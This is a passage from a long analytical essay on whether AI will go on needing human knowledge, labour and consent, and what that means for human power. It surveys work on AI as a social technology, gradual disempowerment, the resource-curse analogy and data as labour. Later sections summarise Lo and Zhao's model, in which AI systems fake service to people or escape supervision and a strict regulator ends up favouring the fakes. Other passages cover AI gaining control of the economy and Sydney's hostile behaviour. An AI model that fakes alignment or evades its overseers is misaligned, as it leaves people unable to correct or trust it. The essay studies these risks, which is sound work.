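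Trivedi and colleagues go further and treat legitimacy as a limit on what an AI may do, one that no gain in efficiency can outweigh. They argue that people affected by an important decision must be able to contribute what they know, challenge the outcome and demand reasons. An AI that imposes a decision takes this away from them, even if the decision is correct. People also disagree about values, and any single objective gives some values priority over others, which settles questions that a democracy deliberately leaves open. Bureaucracies face a similar difficulty when their goals can't be measured on a common scale. Predicting everyone would also require observing them across parts of their lives they normally keep separate.

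We sometimes accept a prediction in place of consent. For example, doctors treat an unconscious patient according to what she would probably have wanted. But they do this because they can't ask her, and few people would accept a doctor who sedated a patient to avoid asking. This suggests that a prediction can be the best available substitute for consent without being equivalent to it.

If consent is required, only people can give it, but they may need to provide very little input. Someone could sign once to authorise an AI to manage her savings for the next ten years. Her consent would continue to mean something only if she could withdraw it and understood roughly what she had agreed to. An AI able to predict her answer perfectly might also choose the wording most likely to make her say yes. A consent requirement therefore protects people only if it also restricts how the AI may seek consent.

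Another limit of the argument for consent is that it binds only an AI or owner that accepts it. The amount *c* has an effect only if someone includes it in the AI's goals. An AI with some other goal would need to know what people want only to anticipate their resistance, and an owner could direct an obedient AI to ignore everyone else's consent.

Trivedi and colleagues offer a practical reason to accept the requirement. People who come to see an arrangement as illegitimate resist it, find ways around it or withdraw, and eventually it stops working. This has often been true of human institutions. But it gives an AI's owner a reason to seek people's consent only if the owner needs their cooperation. An AI that could do their work and manage their resistance would weaken that reason.

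## The theory that AI is a social technology built on human knowledge

An AI that managed people's resistance would have to be an agent, a system that pursues goals. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that it is a mistake to think of large language models as agents. They think a language model has more in common with a library, a market or a bureaucracy than with a mind.

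A language model, like a library, gives people access to what others have written. It can also rework the material, for example by putting a legal argument into plain English or merging ten recipes into one. Farrell and colleagues compare this to how a market conveys knowledge about production through prices. If frost kills half of a country's coffee crop, the price of coffee rises and café owners abroad buy less, though few of them have heard about the frost.

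If every possible AI were a social technology built on human knowledge, people would always be necessary, because AI would have nothing to draw on without them. But the theory consists of several arguments, which differ widely in how much they imply that AI depends on people.

### The people behind an answer

Farrell and colleagues list three kinds of human signal that large models depend on. People wrote the text and made the images in the training data. Tens of thousands of workers rate the models' answers. Users also contribute, because getting useful output takes background knowledge and some ingenuity in writing the prompt.

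On this theory, someone who asks a chatbot to write a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training data. Shalizi adds in a blog post, *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), that a chatbot that explains how to clean up a data file is connecting its user with the people who used to post on Stack Overflow. Researchers with access to a model and its data can trace such connections using influence functions, which estimate how much each document contributed to a particular answer.

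This argument applies only to systems that learned from human signal. AlphaZero learned chess from its own games, and a player who studies it is learning things that no earlier player supplied. The argument also doesn't apply to the small networks that Cowsik and colleagues trained on the output of abstract programs.

The argument is partly true of a language model that practises on its own problems. The Absolute Zero model learned from people how to read and write code, but it then improved on problems that it wrote itself and checked with Python. Its later solutions therefore come partly from human programmers and partly from practice problems that no person wrote.

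Shalizi thinks that if the workers who rate answers use chatbots, this adds links between the user and the original authors but makes "just a chain and not a loop". That seems right for hired raters. R-Zero is closer to a loop, because the model's own most common answers become the labels for its next round of training, although the base model still learned from human text.

Shalizi also mentions a case in which training on a model's own outputs produced something good. A hobbyist built an image generator for pictures of a fantasy world and now trains it almost exclusively on the output of its earlier versions. Shalizi calls it nearly the only artistically interesting AI image generation he has seen. The hobbyist deliberately moves the model away from the patterns in its data, which ordinary training would make it reproduce, and steers it with a large invented vocabulary for style and content.

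Even when a model connects its users with authors, those authors don't have to be alive or still writing. The argument shows only that today's models draw on existing human text.

### Discovery and copying

Farrell and colleagues give a reason why the supply of human knowledge has to continue: "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." Writing, print and markets pass on what people have found out, which is useful only if somebody keeps finding things out. People can observe a changing world, form and revise new ideas about it, and set themselves new goals.

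For example, the farmers in a village might all plant whatever their neighbours planted last year, which saves each of them the cost of running trials. But if the climate becomes drier and nobody tries a new variety, the village will keep planting the old one as the harvests shrink. Somebody has to run trials, but not every farmer does, and an automated test plot that measured yields could do it instead.

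The authors accept that an artificial system could in principle find truths for itself, since human brains do, and they note that some work in robotics attempts something similar. In March 2025 they thought that all such systems were very far from human abilities, and that making language models bigger wouldn't close the gap, because a model that samples likely text has no conception of truth or falsity.

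This describes pretraining better than it describes what developers now do afterwards. Reinforcement learning with Python or Lean rewards a model for answers that pass a check, however unlikely they would be in human text. It is debatable whether a model trained this way has a conception of truth, but it can find things that people hadn't. "Very far" looks out of date for mathematics, given OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean. It still seems reasonable for open-ended research, where the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested dropped their most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours.

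Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals, and intellect, which is what a society has stored up from it. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it can learn it. Shalizi expects large models to give people access to stored intellect but not to creative intelligence. Self-training is an attempt to get creative intelligence as well, and so far it has worked best where software can check the results.

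So the premise about innovation gives people a permanent role only if nothing else can innovate, which the authors don't claim.

### Writers and distributors

AI needs new human knowledge, and someone has to pay for it. Farrell and colleagues describe a tension that comes with every new way of spreading information. Writers and publishers need each other, but publishers make more money when writing is cheap, and writers make more when distribution is cheap. Digital copying had already weakened writers' bargaining position, as the decline of local newspapers shows. Large models may weaken it further, because they process all the available information at once and a few companies own them.

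Suppose, for example, that a local reporter covers council meetings. If residents read a chatbot's summary instead of her article, her newspaper loses the visits that pay her salary. If the newspaper closes, the chatbot has no article to summarise after the next meeting. The AI company needs a continuing supply of her reporting, but like any single supplier, she has almost no bargaining power.

People created new institutions to deal with earlier problems like this, such as libel law and peer review for print, or deposit insurance for banks. Farrell and colleagues stress that these took long, deliberate effort and needed continual revision. A need for human knowledge therefore doesn't guarantee that the people who produce it will get paid. In a field where AI makes its own discoveries, the tension disappears in the worst way for writers, because the company that distributes the knowledge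 also produces it.

### What a summary leaves out

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, develops the comparison of AI to markets and bureaucracies. It defines a social technology as a systematic way of reorganising relations among people. It draws mainly on Herbert Simon, who helped found AI research and also studied economics and public administration.

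Simon's central idea was bounded rationality. People have too little memory, attention and time to work out the best course of action in a complicated world, so they satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Institutions help by dividing a large problem among many people and directing each person's attention to a small part of it.

They also make the world easier to deal with by using coarse-grainings, which are summaries that drop most of the detail. A price summarizes everything that affects a product's supply and demand, and a census category summarizes millions of different lives. Even macaques use coarse-grainings. A macaque signals submission to another that would probably beat it in a fight, and these signals give the troop a rough ranking, so no animal has to remember every past encounter.

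Farrell and Shalizi take their main example from the historian William Cronon's account of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Buyers in other cities couldn't inspect every farmer's wheat, so traders sorted it into a few grades, and buyers could tell from the grade roughly what would arrive. Grading made a national market possible, and it also gave an advantage to the owners of the grain elevators, the large storehouses where farmers sold their crops.

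For example, suppose the top grade required 95% sound kernels. An elevator owner buys one load that is 99% sound and another, at a lower price, that is 92% sound. Mixed in equal parts, they are 95.5% sound, so he can sell all of the wheat as top grade. The first farmer gets nothing extra for wheat well above the standard, and the second gets the lower price for wheat that the owner then sells at the higher one. Farmers felt robbed but found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical.

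A language model is also a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text. Neither its users nor its makers can easily find out which details it has dropped. People it puts at a disadvantage may therefore find this even harder to explain than the farmers did.

The grain trade also shows that a system can depend on people without treating them well. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell describes markets and bureaucracies as vast machineries that run on human beings and cannot care whether they crush the powerless.

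None of this requires AI to go on learning from people. Any system smaller than the world has to simplify it, including one that trained itself. AlphaZero, for example, reduces a chess position to a single number, its estimate of who will win. A society should therefore rely on several summaries that leave out different things, for the same reason that it helps to average judges who make different mistakes. Human officials could provide one of these summaries, but so could a second AI that learned in a different way.

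Simon's work treated people and machines as interchangeable in this respect. In January 1956, he and Allen Newell had written a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer hadn't arrived. As Shalizi recounts, they gave index cards with the program's instructions to graduate students and to Simon's wife and three children, aged nine, eleven and thirteen. Each person carried out one part of the program when called on, and together they proved the theorems. This raises the question of whether computers can, in turn, do the work of a government department.

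### Whether AI agents could run a bureaucracy

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that meets or exceeds human abilities on all decision-making tasks. They say that, almost by definition, such a system may do government work better, more cheaply and on a larger scale than people, so most tasks should go to AI agents by default.

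They describe two ways to organise this. One is a single vast system that copies itself to work in parallel. The other keeps the structure that the sociologist Max Weber described, with fixed duties, written records and a hierarchy, but fills its posts with AI agents. Either should relieve the human limits that Simon identified. For example, agents could divide a policy analyst's job, with one reviewing licensing rules, another checking court decisions and a third contacting outsiders for data. A human administrator would then approve or reject their recommendation.

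Bullock and colleagues want structures that combine AI with human judgement and accountability, rather than handing government over to AI. They point out that nobody can punish an AI, that one model used across many agencies could repeat the same harmful decision in all of them, and that very few people might end up in control.

Farrell and Shalizi reply that this kind of proposal wrongly treats bureaucracies as only a channel for orders from the top, which human officials distort on the way down. Officials at every level also have to choose between goals that have no common measure. During the Depression, for example, the Work Projects Administration in the United States had to both stimulate the economy and help the unemployed immediately, and the best policy for one was not the best for the other.

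More intelligence doesn't remove the difficulty. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, who says "you can't optimize a trade-off". For example, one plan might create 1,000 jobs this winter and attract $1 million of private investment, while another might create 400 jobs and attract $4 million. The first is better only if a job this winter is worth more than $5,000 of investment. A very good forecaster could make all four figures more accurate, but no forecast can determine how much investment a job is worth.

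This is their best reply, because it applies to AGI as well as today's models. If AGI is better than people at every decision, there must be a standard of what is better. There is one for forecasting jobs, but not for weighing jobs against investment. A language model will give an answer if asked to balance the two, but there is no general way to measure whether the answer is good, and so no way to train the model to do better.

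The argument doesn't depend on AI systems needing a training signal from humans, so self-training doesn't affect it. AlphaZero could teach itself chess because the rules define every outcome as a win, a loss or a draw, but no amount of practice would give a welfare agency a comparable score.

But human officials have no optimal answer either. If they can settle for one that is good enough, so can an AI, and a ruler could tell it to value a job at $2,000. Farrell and Shalizi claim that neither current models nor their near successors will be systematically better at such trade-offs than people deciding collectively. This is probably true, though without a measure of success it would be hard to show that either was better. To conclude that people must decide, we also need the premise that they have a right to decide, as Trivedi and colleagues argue.

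Another part of the case concerns how officials coordinate. The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought they do so mostly by adjusting to one another, and that explicit direction from the centre may play only a small part. Lower-level officials also know local circumstances that their superiors don't, so when they seem to distort orders, they are sometimes adapting them sensibly. This is a good objection to a system that only carries out commands, but a weaker one to many AI agents that have the local facts and can negotiate. Bullock and colleagues imagine agents in different agencies bargaining over budgets.

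This part of the argument does, however, depend on a continuing flow of information from people, who must supply the local facts. Officials in China have often inflated the statistics by which their superiors judge them. In the Mao era, exaggerated harvest figures led the central authorities to take too much of the crop, and over 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if today's leaders rely on a language model's reports, junior officials will start shaping the documents it uses. They also cite Yang's argument that repressive states struggle to predict unrest because repression hides the behaviour an AI would have to learn from.

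Better instruments could supply some of this information. Satellite images can be used to estimate a harvest without reports from farmers, but they can't show what people would say if they weren't afraid. A government run entirely by AI would still have to learn about the people it governed, and it would learn more if they were willing to tell it.

Farrell and Shalizi say that speculation about AGI helped inspire DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut back the US federal administration. Someone close to the project told one of them that firing large numbers of experts didn't matter for national security, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

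### Unusual cases

A further objection is that training a statistical model to do well on average worsens its results in rare situations to improve them in common ones. Farrell and Shalizi expect this tradeoff in any AI system that is a statistical model, including kinds that nobody has invented yet.

In a benefits office where 999 of every 1,000 applications are ordinary, a new version of the software could lower the error rate on ordinary applications from 3% to 2% but raise it on unusual ones from 10% to 100%. The overall error rate would still fall, from about 3.0% to 2.1%, so anyone who looked only at the average would install the new version.

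Farrell and Shalizi quote a paper by Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein on how officials and algorithms respond to such applicants. An official can use a case that the rules don't cover to work out what the policy is for, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence. The political scientist Daniel Berliner sees the same weakness when AI summarises public comments on a proposed rule. If only one of 10,000 commenters notices that a new bridge would be too low for fire engines, a summary of the main themes will probably leave that out.

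Bullock and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from an American tax credit for low-paid workers. The tax authority audits these workers at a high rate, and Black single mothers are among those worst affected. This is partly because the software can handle only simple returns, so it concentrates on people who file them. A more capable AI could consider a family's circumstances before starting an audit and also handle the complicated returns of the rich. The example shows that simple software treats unusual people badly, but not how well a more general system would treat them.

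The severity of the problem depends on how the developer trains the system. The average in the benefits example counts each application once, but a developer could count the unusual ones a hundred times. Some self-training methods already do something like this. Absolute Zero rewarded its proposer most for problems that the solver rarely got right, so the model practised what it was bad at, regardless of how common that was in human text. A developer could likewise have a model invent strange benefit claims and train on those.

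This has two problems. Running Python code can't determine the right decision on a benefit claim, so a person or another AI has to judge the answers. A model can also practise only on cases it can generate, which leaves out any that nobody has imagined. SPADE's designer produced nearly identical games when it had no outside documents to draw on.

An official can ask the applicant what happened, which is an advantage when a case doesn't fit. An AI can also ask, if someone has designed it to notice such cases. The applicant's explanation is human input, and the office will need it from each new applicant, but it doesn't need a human official to get it.

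### Societies of AI agents

James Evans, who co-wrote the 2025 article, has since extended the social view to AI systems that work mostly with one another. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. They say that past leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation. Language let each generation build on the knowledge of the last, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. They expect further gains to come the same way, from billions of people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

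Part of their evidence comes from individual models. Evans and Agüera y Arcas, with other colleagues, studied the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B write out before they answer, and found that it often reads like a debate among several points of view that question and correct one another. They tested the effect of this debate by priming and amplifying it, and report that it contributes to the models' higher accuracy on hard problems. Developers hadn't trained the models to reason this way. The conversational style increases even when reinforcement learning rewards a base model only for correct answers.

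No humans take part in a debate inside one model. The base model presumably learned what an argument looks like from human text, but people wrote that text beforehand and add nothing during the debate. AlphaZero is also a reason to doubt that all intelligence has to be social, unless a single network playing against itself counts as social.

The same is true of the larger societies that Evans and colleagues describe. An agent with a hard problem can copy itself, give each copy a part of the task and combine the results. Evans and colleagues propose keeping such agents in order through institutions built from roles. A courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined positions, whoever fills them. In government, they suggest, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might check the government's.

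They add that "humans remain in the loop", but their argument doesn't establish this. If a role matters more than who fills it, an AI that performs the role well can fill it. They say people should stay involved because no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. That is a good reason to separate powers, but two AI systems with different makers and goals might meet that requirement. People could still insist on holding some roles, and might be wise to, but that would be a choice about how to design the institution.

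Institutions would have to choose deliberately to keep people involved. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that states have historically relied on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and so had a reason to keep them involved. If AI could fill every position in an institution, the institution would have no such reason unless its rules reserved positions for people.

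## Theories in which institutions serve people because they need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that states, economies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't run without human work, taxes, soldiers and attention. AI could end this need even if no AI system rebelled or seized power.

People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions need them. A government funded by income tax, for example, has a reason to keep workers healthy even if no voter asks it to. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence may matter more than the first and is hard to notice because no society has ever been without it.

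### What happens when the need goes

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of GDP for over a century. So people do most of the work and most of the buying. A café serves good coffee because its customers have wages to spend. If AI did their jobs, they would have no wages, and the owner might make more money by selling the site for a data centre. Firms would find it hard to avoid handing work to AI, because one that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals.

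People might still own shares or receive payments from the state. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment if people stay comfortable but have less and less control over what the economy does, and absolute disempowerment if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

But at present, the money that AI earns always belongs to a person or an organisation that people control. An economy without human workers could therefore go on serving human wants, though perhaps those of very few people. It would stop serving people altogether only if AI systems owned property themselves or controlled it in practice. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could gain control in practice because it would make too many decisions, too fast, for owners to follow. This is possible, but extreme inequality among people is much easier to foresee.

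Culture depends on people's attention. Ideas and customs have always needed people to adopt them and pass them on, which limits how much harm they can do. A sect that tells its members to starve themselves, for example, ends when they die. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most ideas, a harmful one could keep spreading after its human followers had died.

Kulveit and colleagues give Sydney as an early example of a pattern that machines reproduce easily. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became moody and hostile and called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, later models trained on them, and a few lines of prompting could then make an unrelated model, Llama 3.1, behave similarly. But Sydney spread because people found it interesting. As long as people are the audience and have money to spend, an idea has to appeal to them to spread. This gives people only limited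 protection, because they do adopt harmful beliefs and AI could test thousands of versions of an idea to find the most persuasive.

States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the officials and soldiers can refuse orders. A ruler who wants troops to fire on a crowd needs the troops to obey, and automated weapons would remove that check. AI could also predict protests and break them up early.

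Fixing one of these systems can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can then buy coffee again, but they now depend for their living on a state that no longer needs their work. The companies can also spend part of their profits lobbying for lower taxes.

Pensioners look like a counterexample, because they do little paid work and rich democracies spend a great deal on them. Most politicians fear losing pensioners' votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that elections bind a government only because it needs the cooperation of officials, soldiers and taxpayers, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old. Spending on pensioners therefore can't show what would happen if a state needed nobody. Nothing else can show this directly either, so the theory is hard to test.

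### What oil-rich states show

A rentier state needs its people much less than other states do, because it gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on their work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use such states to predict what governments will do once AI does most of the work. An oil state's ruler gains little from building schools, because educated citizens don't increase the flow of oil. Drago and Laine expect governments that live on taxes from AI companies to lose interest in schools and welfare for the same reason. In 2022, company taxes supplied 11.5% of the average revenue of OECD members, which are mostly rich countries. If their revenue came to look like an oil state's, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the process had begun.

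They also give an older example of how technology changes whom a state needs. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite ruled. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power then spread more widely.

But rulers with similar resource incomes have treated people very differently. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt push some rulers to build welfare states. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats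 would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones, and point out that a ruler who gives in can return to repression later.

Economists have found that the resource curse depends heavily on institutions. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, studied growth from 1965 to 1990 in 42 countries whose resource exports exceeded 10% of GDP. Among the 21 with worse institutions, an increase in resource exports of 10% of GDP was associated with annual growth about 0.85 percentage points slower. Among the 21 with better institutions, the difference was about 0.09 points, which could easily be chance. Botswana, where diamonds provided 40% of GDP, grew faster than any other country.

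Their model explains why institutions might matter. Each entrepreneur either produces goods or tries to grab resource income. Let *R* be the total resource income, *P* the total profit from production if everyone produces, and λ the resource income a producer gets for each dollar a grabber gets. Better institutions mean a higher λ, and everyone produces if

λ ≥ R/(R + P)

λ has to be at least 0.2 if resource income is a quarter of production profits, and at least 0.8 if it is four times those profits. If income from AI works like income from oil, institutions that are good enough today could fail as AI income grows. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006) add in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?* that resources may make bad institutions worse.

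These results are about growth, and a country can grow while its people lose power. The evidence on democracy is disputed. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) objected that earlier studies mostly compared countries with one another, so a lasting difference between two countries could look like an effect of oil. It followed countries over long periods and found that resource dependence did not make democracy less likely. Others have rerun the analysis and found that it did in more recent decades, after many governments had nationalised their oil industries. The timing fits the theory, because a government can live on oil income only if it receives that income.

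Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine credit its government, since Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Impact of oil richness for the Norwegian economy*, also credit the technical difficulty of offshore drilling, which stimulated productive industry. So Norway's oil created a need for skilled people. The state also gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from taxing workers, but its government has always needed its citizens.

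The analogy with oil therefore supports a warning about weak institutions better than a prediction about all institutions. It may also understate the danger, because rulers with oil money still need human soldiers, whom AI could replace.

### A model of machines that depend on people

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would probably "treat us kindly" because they depended on us for their existence. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, work out when this would be true. In their model, AI depends on people for repairs rather than data.

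A lineage is a group of AI systems that share weights and behaviour, such as one company's family of models. It has many instances, each using a fixed amount of computing. Instances leave successors in every generation, which lasts from a few months to a year. Behaviour that leads to more successors becomes more common, even if the systems don't want anything.

An instance can spend a fraction *c* of its resources on a service to people, or spend everything on its own replication. With probability *p*, a shock such as a failure of shared software hits the whole lineage at once. These are the average numbers of successors:

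| What the instance does | Normal generation | Generation with a shock |
|---|---|---|
| Serves people | m(1 − c) | s·h_H + h_A |
| Serves itself | m | (1 − s)·h_H + h_A |

Here *m* is the number of successors an instance normally leaves, h_A is the number it can leave after a shock without help, and h_H is the number that human repair adds. People repair an instance that served them with probability *s*, and one that didn't with probability 1 − *s*. If *s* is 1, they repair every instance that served them and no others, and if *s* is ½, they are equally likely to repair either kind.

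Let *f* be the share of instances that serve people. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

I(f) = p log[h_A + (1 − s)h_H + f(2s − 1)h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cf)]

The share that makes this largest is

f\* = p/c − (1 − p)/(2s − 1) × [(1 − s) + h_A/h_H]

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number, and 1 if it gives more than 1. Serving people works like insurance, with *c* as the premium and human repair as the payout. The term p/c is larger when shocks are frequent and service is cheap. The bracket contains two reasons not to buy the insurance, which are that people repair some instances that never helped them and that the lineage can repair itself.

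If shocks come in 2% of generations and service costs 10% of resources, these are the shares of instances that serve people:

| How often people choose correctly | No self-repair | Self-repair a tenth of human repair | Self-repair a quarter of human repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 20% | 10% | 0 |
| 95% | 15% | 4% | 0 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even with complete dependence and perfect judgement, only a fifth of the instances serve people. Adding rewards in normal generations works much better. If people also give each instance a reward equal to a fraction *B* of what it normally earns in those generations, the whole lineage serves them when (2s − 1)B ≥ c. With 95% accuracy, a reward of about 11% of normal earnings is enough.

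A lineage can become less dependent on people by investing in its own repair. Each unit of resources spent on serving people yields (2s − 1)h_H/c units of human repair, which is 9 if accuracy (s) is 95%, service takes 10% of resources (c = 0.1) and h_H is 1. Once a unit spent on the lineage's own back-up systems yields more repair than that, selection favours spending nothing on people. The change is sudden because the lineage does best by putting all its protection resources into whichever kind yields more repair per unit.

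The incentive to serve people can also weaken because there are too few people for a growing AI population. Suppose people always choose correctly and can add 1,000 successors in total after a shock, while each instance can leave 0.1 successors without help. With the same shock rate and cost as in the table, serving people is no longer worthwhile once there are more than about 2,040 instances. If the lineage can keep growing without human repair, it eventually passes that size permanently. If it can't, shocks keep shrinking it, and it may start serving people again. This argument fails if one software patch repairs every copy, as Lo and Zhao assume elsewhere in their analysis.

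People may also stop choosing carefully. Working out which systems deserve repair takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit, so in the model people who skip this work can increase faster than those who do it. A real society could counter this by paying inspectors out of taxes.

Some AI instances may keep serving people, but too few for the human population to survive. Suppose each instance that serves itself harms people as much as each instance that serves people helps them, and AI's influence grows without limit. If AI can also outgrow people without their help, the human population survives only if more than half of the instances serve it. When AI can repair itself and the amount of human repair depends on the number of people, luck can decide the outcome. In 52% of 1,000 simulations from one starting point, enough instances came to serve people within ten human generations. AI that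 can't repair itself at all never drives the human population to zero, because fewer people do less repair, and the next shocks then shrink the AI population.

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, since nobody can yet measure most of the quantities. A more basic difficulty is that companies now decide which AI models to repair and copy, and they mostly choose the profitable ones. These often serve their customers but may harm everyone else. In Lo and Zhao's terms, people are accurately rewarding AI for something other than serving humanity.

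### Why being needed may not bring power

Those who need something from people can get it by force as well as by payment, so being needed gives people power only if they can refuse. Plantation owners needed enslaved workers and treated them brutally. After the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, wages in England eventually rose, while landlords in much of eastern Europe came to bind peasants to the land.

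People might be able to use AI's need for human input as leverage by treating their data as labour. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Leonard Goff and colleagues argue that technology companies treat users' data as a free by-product when they should pay for it as work. They suggest that users form unions to bargain over it.

The arithmetic supports the case for unions. Suppose 100 million people contribute to a data set worth $10 billion, and its value grows with the logarithm of the number of contributors, *n*:

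V(n) = k log n

One more contributor then adds about k/n, which is $5.43. If the company pays every contributor that amount, they receive $543 million in total, about 5% of the data's value. A union that could withdraw all the data at once could bargain over the whole $10 billion. But if the company could produce equally good synthetic data for $1 billion, it would never pay the union more than that. And if the company already had a copy of the data, the union would have nothing to withdraw.

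Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues argue that the value of each additional contribution of data may not keep falling, because more data can make entirely new tasks possible. The argument is most plausible for work such as a surgeon's explanation of a rare operation, but it helps few of the people whose messages and photographs went into the first models.

Recent payments have mostly gone to whoever had a legal right or could organise. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year for its content. The money went to Reddit, not to the people who wrote the posts. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won limits on studios' use of AI. They had a union, and the studios had no good substitute for them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, over pirated copies of their work. The authors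 could no longer withhold their books, since Anthropic already had them, but the law gave them a claim.

Copyright could keep producing payments after AI no longer needed new writing. People would then rely on a legal right for income, and would need a reason other than AI's need for their writing to expect governments and AI companies to respect that right.

### Institutions that could last without the need

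Law may protect people because it is useful to machines. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that sharing law with future machines matters more than sharing values with them. Machines that trade with one another need rules about who owns what. If they took one group's property, every other owner would have reason to fear being next. People could therefore keep their land and shares, and live on the income, even if they did no useful work.

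Machines could, however, agree on a rule that leaves people out. European settlers in North America respected one another's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there. Their property law still worked among themselves because everyone could tell who belonged to which group. Property rights also protect only people who own property, and a pension buys less if AI companies bid up the price of food and land.

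Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, so that they have more to gain from peaceful trade with people than from conflict. This would give AI systems a reason to obey the law, but that reason again depends partly on their needing people, because the gains from trade shrink if people have little to offer.

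AI systems might also keep human institutions going because they value them. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such attempts, even if Anthropic itself makes the request. If this works, training would lead AI systems to refuse as conscience has led soldiers to refuse. People would have to choose and test the values, but an AI that held them securely would then need no further human input to act on them.

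Training may not instil the values, or they may not last. Lo and Zhao show how quickly selection could undo them once people no longer control which systems get copied. If serving people takes 5% of an AI's resources and brings no advantage, the ratio of fully aligned systems to selfish ones falls to roughly 8% of its starting value after 50 AI generations, or about one human generation. Kulveit and colleagues add that each system might faithfully do what its user asks while the economy drifts away from what people want. Lasting respect for institutions could also preserve unjust ones. A perfectly law-abiding AI in the United States of 1850 would have returned people who escaped slavery, so an AI that values institutions also has to let people change them.

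Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to stay in control because they will choose to. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change industry because factories had to reorganise around it. They also distinguish capability from power, since an extremely capable system can still have no authority to spend money or launch a product. They expect more and more human work to be instructing and supervising AI, using audits, limits on access and automatic cut-offs. Companies have some incentive to keep this control because unreliable AI is bad for business, and regulation can strengthen that incentive.

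This theory can hold even if AI never needs another human example or rating, but only if people keep insisting on control. Kulveit and colleagues think competition will make that difficult. A law that binds every competitor removes much of the competitive pressure within a country, but countries also compete with one another. The rapid growth of Claude's role in Anthropic's research suggests that AI companies are already changing faster than electrified factories did. Other industries may change much more slowly.

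Strict supervision can also backfire. Lo and Zhao consider a regulator that reduces the replication of any AI it judges selfish and is wrong one time in ten. An AI uses 10% of its resources to serve people, 15% to fake service, and 20% to escape supervision. Genuine service is the most successful strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an AI's successors. A smaller penalty leaves selfish AIs with more successors than genuine ones, even after they are punished. A larger one favours faking, because the regulator sometimes punishes genuine service by mistake but never catches the fakes. Better evaluation widens the range of penalties that work, so people who want to stay in control need to be able to tell genuine service from faked service.

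The theories differ most in what they predict for a world in which AI needs nothing from people.

| Theory | Human input it requires | What follows if AI no longer needs that input |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a social technology | Human writing and new human discoveries | People lose this source of importance, though they may still have a right to decide |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Work, taxes, military service and attention | Economies, states and cultures drift away from what people want |
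| *The Intelligence Curse* | Work that governments and companies can profit from | The powerful stop investing in people, unless strong institutions prevent it |
| Lo and Zhao's coevolution model | Repair and rewards, directed at AI that serves people | Selection favours AI that serves itself |
| Data as labour | A continuing supply that people can withhold together | Payments end, unless the law requires them |
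| Law as a means of coordination | None, provided people remain legal owners | Owners keep their property while the same law covers people and AI |
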